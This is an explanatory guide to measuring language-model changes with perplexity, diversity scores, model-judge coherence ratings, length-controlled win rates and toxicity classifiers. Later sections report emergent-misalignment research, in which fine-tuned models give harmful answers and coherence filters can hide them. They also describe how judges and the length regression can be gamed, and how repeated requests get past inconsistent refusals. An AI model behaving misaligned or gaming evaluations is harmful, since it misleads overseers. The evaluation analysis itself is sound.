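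Held-out perplexity also works well for comparing closely related models that share a tokeniser, especially when a change should leave the model's predictions the same, as when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Both versions are scored on the same tokens, so the developer can compare them document by document and see whether a rise in perplexity is general or comes from a few texts. The comparison still shows only how well each version predicts that text. Human raters are needed to judge whether users would notice a difference.

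A perplexity figure means little unless readers know how it was computed. The developer should report whether people or the model wrote the text, which model and tokeniser were used to score it, and whether the scoring model was given the prompt. For generated text, the developer should also report the temperature and the number and length of the outputs, and ideally include a comparison at equal length. The report should also state the averaging method, because perplexity calculated from pooled log probabilities can rise while the average of separate perplexities falls, or the reverse.

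## Diversity of wording, meaning and useful answers

Quality scores rarely show how much a model's outputs differ, because a person or a model judge usually rates one answer at a time. A model could therefore start giving the same joke to everyone who asks for one without its quality score falling. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found that over 90% of 67 benchmark papers from two conferences evaluated only a single or best answer.

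Outputs can vary within one text, among several answers to the same prompt, and across answers to different prompts. Updating a model can change one of these kinds of variety without changing the others. For example, a model that opens every reply with "Great question!" may still suggest ten different destinations to ten people who ask where to go on holiday. Within a single text, low variety is mostly repetition, which also lowers perplexity.

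To separate variety for one prompt from variety across prompts, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, take any score D for a set of texts and apply it in two ways:

per-prompt diversity = average over all prompts of D(the answers to that prompt)

cross-prompt diversity = D(one answer from each prompt).

### How the scores work

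An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The most common word-based score is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams,

counted over all the answers in the set. It tends to fall as answers get longer, because common words recur. Kirk and colleagues therefore use a length-adjusted form, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides by the number of different n-grams that random text of the same length would contain on average. For single words, with C words in the answers and a vocabulary of V,

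EAD = number of different words / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᶜ)).

With a vocabulary of 1,000, a random text of 100 words contains about 95 different words, and one of 1,000 words contains about 632. Distinct-1 therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.63 although the source hasn't changed, while EAD stays at 1. Real writers use some words far more often than others, so EAD corrects for length only approximately.

Self-BLEU applies the word-overlap score BLEU to a model's own answers. It compares each answer with all the others and averages the results. Leaving aside BLEU's penalty for short texts,

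BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the other answers. A high self-BLEU means that the answers are alike.

Embedding-based diversity tries to measure meaning. A sentence-embedding model turns each answer into a vector, ideally so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, and

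embedding diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

A developer can also sort k answers into groups with the same content and count the groups. Zhang and colleagues call this count distinctₖ. They put two answers in different groups only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

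### Ten answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how to spend Saturday and gets these two sets of suggestions. Every answer has six words, so length can't affect the comparison.

| One idea, five wordings | Five ideas, one template |
|---|---|
| Why not go for a swim? | You could spend the day swimming. |
| Head down to the local pool. | You could spend the day painting. |
| Swimming would be a good choice. | You could spend the day baking. |
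| Get your trunks and do lengths. | You could spend the day hiking. |
| Take a dip at the baths. | You could spend the day reading. |

The swimming answers contain 27 different words out of 30, and the template answers only 10. Each template answer shares 5 of its 6 words, 4 of its 5 two-word sequences, 3 of its 4 three-word sequences and 2 of its 3 four-word sequences with the other answers. The product of these four fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root, 0.76, is the template answers' self-BLEU. No two-word sequence occurs twice in the swimming answers, so their self-BLEU is 0.

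| Score | One idea, five wordings | Five ideas, one template |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Number of distinct answers | 1 | 5 |

All the word-based scores rank the swimming answers as more diverse, although a user would learn more from the template answers. EAD ranks the two sets in the same order as distinct-1 because they have the same length. An embedding-based score should rank the template answers as more diverse, but their shared wording may make their vectors similar, so the result depends on the embedding model.

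Scores that reward a model only for how much its outputs differ from each other also reward nonsense. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that a model generating random words gets a perfect self-BLEU.

### How well the scores agree with people

Tevet and Berant (2020) ran a large version of this comparison in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then rephrased one of their responses five times. For each of three tasks, this produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 with only varied wording. The table gives the share of sets classified correctly using each score with the best possible cut-off, where guessing would get 50%.

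| Score | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n did better than guessing because people who express different ideas usually need different words. The complete reversal in the Saturday example is therefore an extreme case. Such reversals are probably more common with chat models, which tend to reuse a template, than with crowdworkers told to vary their wording. Tevet and Berant also selected sets of replies on which distinct-n did not correlate with variety of content. On those sets, human ratings still correlated with variety of content at 0.70, and sentence embeddings at 0.60.

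In another test, Tevet and Berant had language models write the responses at different temperatures. Distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than human ratings did, with Spearman correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 for distinct-n and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording. A developer who raises the temperature because distinct-n fell after an update may therefore restore the score but not the lost ideas. The test used GPT-2 and another model from the same period, so current models may respond differently.

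In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, human raters gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, then to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and stable results required about ten ratings for each of 200 sets.

### The effect of length

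Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared diversity scores on summaries that six models wrote of 500 news articles. These scores measure variety across prompts, since each summary covers a different article. Shaib and colleagues recommend the compression ratio, which is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their size after compression with the program gzip. Repetitive text compresses well and gets a high ratio.

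The first three sentences of the articles had a compression ratio of 2.37, and the complete articles had a ratio of 2.62. The same journalists wrote both, so the complete articles look less diverse mainly because longer text contains more repetition for the program to compress. To remove this effect, Shaib and colleagues cut all the summaries of an article to the length of the shortest one.

| Summaries | Average length | Compression ratio | Ratio at equal length |
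|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

StableLM looked the most repetitive before the summaries were shortened, but Llama-2 did afterwards. Llama-2's ratio rose with the shortening, perhaps because its summaries often began in the same way. Shortening outputs hides repetition near the end of long answers, but it is practical for comparing two versions of one model because the developer has all the outputs.

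Self-BLEU depended little on length. The version of BERTScore that compares outputs with one another barely differed between human and machine text, and Shaib and colleagues advise against relying on it. Because they collected no human judgements of diversity, their study shows which scores duplicate each other and which depend on length, but not which match what readers notice.

### Counting useful answers

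To count ideas automatically, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, so a wrong match becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. If the classifier randomly mistook a fifth of all different pairs for equivalent ones, it would sort ten different answers into about 5.5 groups on average. Its error rate must be lower for some kinds of text, since one model in a later study averaged more than eight groups. Still, the count may understate the variety of answers from the most diverse models.

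A count of ideas gives a bad idea the same credit as a good one. The simplest remedy is a quality bar, where the developer counts only the groups that contain at least one answer scoring above a fixed level. Zhang and colleagues use a smoother version. They imagine a user who looks at one answer and asks for another with probability p, again and again. With uᵢ as the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10,

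utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × sum over i of pⁱ⁻¹ × (uᵢ if answer i is new, otherwise 0).

The paper uses p = 0.8 and k = 10, so the first answer has a weight of 0.224. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times scores 0.224 × 8 = 1.8, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5. With p = 0.2, the repetitive model would score higher, at 6.4 to 5. The developer should therefore choose p to suit how people use the product.

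NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts that should get varied answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1. These are some of the results:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
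| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers, but many were poor, so its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more diverse than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at one university.

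The quality part of these figures comes from a version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was the least accurate on single Arena votes of the reward models compared earlier. Errors in its preferences therefore also affect the utility score. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't describe current ones.

Le Bronnec and colleagues separate quality from diversity by comparing a model's texts with human ones. They embed thousands of texts from each source and draw a ball around each text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same source. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside the balls around human texts. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside the balls around model texts. A model that writes well but only about one topic gets high precision and low recall. Isolated texts have very large balls, so a few of them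 can distort both measures.

### What preference training does to diversity

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF on versions of LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, for summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 1 and measured their variety with EAD, sentence embeddings and a model that detects whether sentences contradict each other. RLHF produced much less varied answers to the same prompt than supervised fine-tuning did, and on some of the measures its answers to different prompts were also more alike. But it did better on unfamiliar kinds of input, as judged by GPT-4. Kirk and colleagues say that all their measures agree well with human judgement, but given Tevet and Berant's results, this overstates how well word counts agree. RLHF's loss of variety still appeared on several kinds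 of measure, so the finding doesn't depend on word counts alone.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how training Llama-3-8B as an assistant changed the diversity of its answers. They sampled ten answers per prompt before and after the training, using open-ended prompts from real chats.

| Version | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average quality |
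|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| After assistant training | 2.58 | 7.62 |

If Wang, Yang and colleagues used NoveltyBench's quality scale, which starts at 1, nearly all the original model's answers got the lowest possible mark. Their average was 1.28, so at most 7% of them can have reached 5. The trained model's answers averaged 7.62, so at least 60% of them reached 5. If only distinct answers scoring at least 5 were counted, the trained model would probably have more of them, despite having far fewer distinct answers overall.

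This kind of comparison doesn't show which training step reduced the variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats supervised fine-tuning as a separate cause and proposes a different training loss that preserves more variety at similar quality. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured a series of models after each step and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of single tokens and of complete answers differently. A developer who wants to know which step reduced variety therefore has to test the model after each one.

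Preference training can reduce variety even if the reward model makes no mistakes. At the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer that answer only 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the optimal model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to give that answer as the other, so it chooses it in 88% of the cases where it gives one of the two. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it still pushes the model towards one answer where readers are almost evenly divided.

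Yang (2026) adds in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that assistant training concentrates probability especially strongly at the start of an answer, so the model commits to one approach early. The model may still be able to produce other ideas. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when they could see their earlier answers and had to produce a different one. Wang, Yang and colleagues let the original model choose some of the words and the trained model the rest, which improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the best alternative. Yang reports that this method also made answers less similar on Artificial Hivemind, a 2025 test that measures, among other things, how much a model repeats itself across samples.

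### When lower diversity is a loss and when it is a gain

Lower diversity is a loss when good answers disappear. In creative work, users often want several different suggestions, and readers may notice if many writers use the same ones. Shaib and colleagues analysed stories of about 370 words that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with an instruction-tuned successor. The compression ratios, which are higher for more repetitive text, were 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06 respectively, and the four other scores gave the same order. The differences are small, but length can't explain them.

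Questions of opinion raise a similar problem on a larger scale. If 60% of people favour one answer and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority's answer may satisfy most users, but it never gives the minority's answer, even across millions of conversations. Developers can't detect this from ratings of single answers, so they have to compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution among people.

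Repeated sampling also depends on variety. Programmers may generate ten solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Suppose the old version has a 30% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while the new version always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30% to 50%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls from 97% to 50%. Where the attempts diverge can also matter. On a multiple-choice test, Yang found that a majority vote over several answers did better when the answers branched off early than late.

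On questions with one correct answer, such as the capital of Australia, lower diversity is an improvement if the model settles on the right answer. If it settles on a wrong one, its answers become more consistent but not more accurate, so diversity scores on these questions need a separate check of correctness.

Consistency also helps with refusals. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous request on each attempt, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A model that always refuses 95% of dangerous requests and always answers the other 5% has the same average refusal rate, but repeating a refused request never gets an answer. However, the requests it does answer work every time.

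A diversity score averaged over all prompts combines prompts that call for varied answers with factual questions and dangerous requests. The developer should report a separate score for each group, and decide in advance which prompts belong to it and how large a drop in diversity is acceptable.

### Settings that must stay the same

Temperature directly changes the diversity of a model's output. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, He and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formula, in which a token with probability pᵢ gets a new probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T) at temperature T. If a model chooses between two first words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5. Some sampling methods also exclude unlikely tokens, so a developer comparing diversity has to keep both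 the temperature and the cut-off fixed.

Nadeem and colleagues compared three such sampling methods on GPT-2 and found that they gave about the same quality at the same level of diversity, so changing the settings mostly traded one for the other. When comparing a model before and after an update, it helps to test both versions at several temperatures and plot quality against the number of distinct answers. If the new version can match the old one on both at a higher temperature, the update has done no lasting harm on these measures. Changing the temperature won't repair the loss if the new version can only match the old one's variety at lower quality.

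Diversity scores also depend on the number of samples. If a model has m equally likely ideas, k samples contain on average m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ) of them. For ten ideas, the average is about 6.5 in ten samples and 8.1 in sixteen, so counts from NoveltyBench's ten samples aren't comparable with counts from sixteen. Distinct-n usually falls with more samples because the total amount of text grows. Precision and recall need far more data, and Le Bronnec and colleagues found that these scores became stable only at about 3,000 texts.

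Preference training often makes answers longer, so the two versions' answers may differ in length even with identical settings. The developer should report average lengths and repeat word-based scores on answers cut to equal length. Counts of distinct answers need a different check, because a long answer may contain several suggestions. If a model switches from giving one holiday idea per answer to listing five, ten samples might contain fewer distinct answers even though each user sees more ideas.

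## Coherence and overall quality scores from model judges

A text is coherent if its parts fit together and fit the prompt. Perplexity and diversity scores don't measure this directly, so developers mostly use a model judge to grade coherence, either separately or as part of overall quality.

Coherence is easy to confuse with fluency, correctness and helpfulness. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft:

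| Answer | Fluent | Coherent | Correct | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for six minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six minute boil egg, then in cold water put. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boil it for 25 minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| That depends on the egg. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft things are often yellow. The timer is therefore a hen. | Yes | No | No | No |

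A higher coherence score therefore doesn't show that answers became more accurate or more useful. A general quality score mixes all four properties in unknown proportions.

### Scoring coherence

The method that needs the least compute uses sentence embeddings. It averages the cosine similarity of neighbouring sentences, or compares the whole answer with the prompt. When neighbouring sentences are compared, a text that repeats one sentence gets a perfect score of 1, while a good explanation that moves from a rule to an example may score lower.

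Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning. In the study by Wu and colleagues, embedding similarity matched human ratings worst on Mistral's answers to prompts from real chats. Those answers were about three times as long as the other models' answers. The correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.57 for BLEU. Judging whether a whole text is coherent is probably harder than judging whether two answers are similar.

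Trained evaluators are language models that developers fine-tune for grading. UniEval (Zhong and colleagues, 2022) answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent, and its score is the probability of "yes". It learned largely from good texts and automatically damaged copies, so it may miss kinds of incoherence absent from the damaged copies.

The wording of a model judge's prompt determines what its score means. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, print a common kind of coherence prompt, in which 0 means that the text isn't valid English, 50 means that the answer rambles, and 100 means that it shows clear understanding and contains no hallucinations. The judge must also ignore correctness, so it's unclear how it should grade a well-organised answer that invents a fact. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses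 a shorter prompt, in which the judge assesses whether the answer is clear, relevant and well structured. Both studies count an answer as coherent if it scores above 50, although a 50 may not mean the same thing under the two prompts.

Judges also tend to give round numbers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found only six different coherence scores among 2,100 answers from one set of models. If a cut-off falls on a common score, the result can depend on whether that score is included. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues used a judge that also scored answers for harmfulness, with low scores for harmful ones. For one model, 42% of answers counted as harmful if a score of exactly 30 was included, and 27% if it was not.

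A developer can avoid this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. If the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 90 a probability of 0.4, the score is 84. With this method, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues got 33% under either rule. The method only works if the judge's tokeniser treats each number as one token. Nadaf's judge wrote numbers digit by digit, so a score of 85 would have been recorded as 8, and every answer would have been rejected as incoherent without raising an error.

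### Agreement with people

SummEval (Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) contains human ratings of news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to test *G-Eval*, which has GPT-4 grade each quality from written instructions. G-Eval's scores had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings across the four qualities, which was better than earlier metrics but far from human-level agreement.

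Later studies cover different tasks. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents, and its judge compares each answer with a reference answer. *BenGER* (2026) tests legal reasoning in German. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare chatbots' answers with its own, then checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena.

| Study | What the judge assesses | Level | Agreement with people |
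|---|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | Correctness, with a reference answer | Single outputs | 93% of labels match |
| *Judge's Verdict* | Accuracy of answers | Single outputs | κ = 0.81 for Llama 3 70B |
| G-Eval | Quality of summaries | Single outputs | Spearman about 0.5 |
| *BenGER* | Legal answers, pass or fail | Single outputs | κ = 0.40 |
| Han and Kim | Preference between chat answers | Single outputs | κ = 0.05 to 0.30 |
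| Han and Kim | Preference between chat answers | Ranking of 9 systems | τ = 0.17 to 0.89 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Preference between chat answers | Ranking of 38 systems | Spearman 0.94 |

Model judges agree with people best when they only have to compare an answer with a reference, but even then they make mistakes that people wouldn't. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges tended to mark answers correct in unclear cases, and some accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as a correct answer to a factual question. The *BenGER* figure comes from only 15 answers. On the same answers, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human grade, but a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9.

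A more capable judge doesn't necessarily rank systems more like users do. In Han and Kim's study, the rankings by Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had a τ of 0.67 with the human ranking, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89. GPT-6 Luna, another low-cost model, reached only 0.17. Han and Kim point out that agreeing with Arena voters doesn't make a verdict more correct, and the stronger models may be noticing errors that voters miss. Also, with nine systems, the difference between 0.67 and 0.89 is only four pairs ranked in a different order.

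Developers without human labels often check one judge against another, but this does little to catch errors the judges share. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lawyers might rank the models differently. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges compared chat answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed 60.6% of the time, though some of that disagreement must be voter noise.

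If the judge changes between the two measurements, the score can change even when the model has not. In *BenGER*, different judges gave noticeably different scores to the same answers, although they ranked the systems in nearly the same order. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the before-and-after difference separately for each of two judges, then averages the two differences. This cancels out a judge's strictness when it applies equally to both versions of the model, but not when the judge is stricter with the new version's style.

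### Biases with measured sizes

#### Answer order

Han and Kim showed every pair of answers to the judges in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 11% of pairs for Opus 5.5 and on 21.5% for GPT-6 Luna, counting changes to or from a tie.

Suppose a judge always picks the answer shown first on 20% of pairs and judges the rest fairly. If the developer always shows the new version first, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of pairs even when the two versions are equally good. Randomising the order removes this advantage, but the biased verdicts still pull the result towards 50%, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. Judging each pair in both orders, as Han and Kim did, also shows which verdicts depend on the order, and they counted those as ties.

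#### Length and formatting

Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length by changing only the instruction given to a model. GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers were the baseline, which set their win rate at 50% by definition. The same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% with the concise instruction to 24.4% with the detailed one. Changing one sentence in the prompt affected the win rate more than many real model updates do.

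These figures overstate the bias if the concise answers left out something useful. Dubois and colleagues also report that human annotators had similar preferences for length and style in earlier data, but they think models can exploit the judge's preferences more than people's.

The effect of formatting is harder to measure. Dubois and colleagues list judges' preference for answers with bullet points or numbered lists among the known biases but don't measure it. A developer can estimate it by having the judge compare each answer with a copy that has the same words but no list formatting.

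#### A judge's own outputs

Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same systems. The table gives each system's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with one row for each judge:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
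| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also scored the other three systems higher, by 6.9 points on average. That leaves about 6 points of bias toward itself. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives about 8.5 points. All three judges still ranked the systems in the same order, because the differences between the systems were mostly larger than the bias.

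Newer judges differ in whether they favour systems from their own company. Han and Kim found that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured such systems more than human voters did, while Haiku 4.5 favoured them less. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own maker, OpenAI.

A judge model's bias toward one company's models largely cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, because both versions come from the same family. But if the developer fine-tuned the new version on the judge's own answers, that version resembles the judge more than the old one does, and its win rate may rise for that reason alone.

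### What the win rate would be at equal length

AlpacaEval compares a model with a baseline on 805 instructions, and its original win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model. Dubois and colleagues adjust this for length with a logistic regression. For each instruction, it predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ).

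Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. d is the length difference on that instruction, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function flattens out, so 2,000 extra words have little more effect than 1,000. The last term accounts for some instructions being easier or harder for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions.

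For example, suppose θ = 0, φ = 0.8, the last term is zero and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The answer's predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.8 × 0.76) = 65%. Removing the length term lowers it to 50%.

The adjustment made the scores much less sensitive to the instruction about length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate had ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones, and after the adjustment it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may themselves reward length, so agreement with Arena is not proof that the adjustment removed the right amount of length's effect.

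#### When longer answers are better answers

The equal-length win rate is misleading if an update improves answers by adding something they lacked. Suppose the new version's answers are as long as the old ones on half of the prompts and longer on the other half because of these additions. The judge picks the new version in 50% of the equal-length pairs and 80% of the others. The win rate is 65% over all pairs but 50% over the equal-length pairs, which exclude the improved answers.

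| What the extra text contains | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Share of prompts on which careful readers prefer the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that the old version left out | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Padding that impresses only the judge | 65% | 50% | 50% |

The judge's verdicts and the answer lengths are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish real improvement from padding. Doing so requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts on the pairs where the new answer is longer. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 20 comparisons are enough to distinguish an 80% preference from a 50% one. Dubois and colleagues state their assumption that the adjusted figure is for someone who wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length.

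The regression also needs some prompts on which the two versions' answers are about equally long. If the new version always writes 200 extra words, the data contain no equal-length pairs, and the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation. A developer can check this estimate by asking the new version to match the length of the old version's answers and repeating the comparison, although the instruction may change the quality of the answers.

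The length adjustment can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only those that were much better than usual and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to short length, which gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one, so it makes sense to report both win rates and the average lengths.

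### Coherence as a filter

Researchers also use coherence scores to decide which answers to count. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score met a cut-off of 50.

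The filter has a good purpose. As Nadaf explains, a judge may give nonsense a low alignment score, so without the filter a model that had merely broken down could look malicious. But the filter can also hide harmful answers. Domingues and colleagues use a rate with only coherent answers in the denominator:

filtered rate = coherent misaligned answers / coherent answers.

Suppose a developer steers a misaligned model to make it safer. The steering disrupts the model's text mainly when it starts to write something harmful, so many harmful answers become rambling but still recommend the same things. These are the invented results for 1,000 answers from each version:

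| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 960 | 600 |
| Coherent answers with a low alignment score | 240 | 60 |
| Incoherent answers with a low alignment score | 10 | 190 |
| **Filtered rate** | **25%** | **10%** |
| Coherent misaligned answers as a share of all answers | 24% | 6% |
| **Unfiltered rate: all low alignment scores as a share of all answers** | **25%** | **25%** |

The filtered rate falls by more than half, although 250 answers still have a low alignment score. It falls because the answers the filter removed were more often misaligned than those it kept. If the steering had disrupted harmful and harmless answers equally often, the filtered rate would have stayed at 25%, but the share of all answers would still have fallen.

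The developer should therefore report the filtered rate, the unfiltered rate, the share of answers that are coherent, and the share of all answers that are both coherent and misaligned. Alignment scores for incoherent text are unreliable, so the unfiltered rate isn't the true rate either. The true rate fell from 24% to 6% if every incoherent answer is harmless, but rose from 28% to 46% if every one is harmful. People can narrow this range by reading a random sample of the 400 incoherent answers.

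A similar collapse happened when Nadaf steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misalignment with increasing strength. At one strength, 98.1% of answers were coherent, and 45.4% of all answers were both coherent and misaligned. At the next strength, these figures were 4.7% and 5.4%. (The 5.4% can exceed the 4.7% presumably because Nadaf averaged it over prompts and left out answers close to the training topic.) The drop from 45.4% to 5.4% made the model seem to have recovered, but 87.4% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

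Nadaf found that filtering out incoherent answers made no difference for fine-tuned models, whose answers were all coherent. Other fine-tuned models do give incoherent answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data and collected 1,200 answers from each of two versions. The version trained on unpopular tastes in art and music gave 918 coherent answers, and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. For the version trained on answers with a scatological theme, the figures were 4.5% and 3.9%. The gap between the two versions is 1.4 percentage points among coherent answers but 0.6 among all answers, so more than half of the filtered gap comes from the filter.

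Filtering can also remove refusals from the denominator. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops answers with low coherence and then those without a numerical alignment score, which include refusals. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful and 80 harmless answers, then starts refusing 40 of the requests that it used to answer harmlessly. The rate of harmful answers rises from 20% to 20/60 = 33%, although their number hasn't changed. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator when refusing is acceptable, as with dangerous requests. They exclude refusals from tests that need an answer to compare with a reference, and report the refusal rate separately.

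The cut-off needs the same care, since one variant in *Conditional misalignment* uses 99 instead of 50. Domingues and colleagues repeat their analysis with cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 to see whether the ranking of models changes. A developer comparing two versions of one model should fix the main cut-off in advance and check whether the difference between them keeps its sign at the other cut-offs.

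## Toxicity and harm scores after safety training

Developers use safety training to make a model refuse dangerous requests and write less abusive text. They usually measure the result by how often a classifier flags the model's output. That rate falls if the model does less harm, but it also falls if the model starts refusing nearly everything, or if its harmful answers change so that the classifier misses them.

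### What the classifiers label

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that people would call a text toxic. Researchers have relied heavily on Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on labelled online comments. It defines toxic language as language rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, so polite instructions for making a poison don't count. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means a text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is a worse insult.

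The usual test, RealToxicityPrompts, contains 100,000 openings of English web texts. The model continues each one 25 times, and the "probability of toxicity" is the share of openings with at least one continuation whose toxicity score is above 0.5. This measure makes rare toxic output visible but understates differences between more toxic models. If 8% of a model's continuations are toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − 0.92²⁵ = 88%. Halving the rate to 4% lowers that chance only to 64%.

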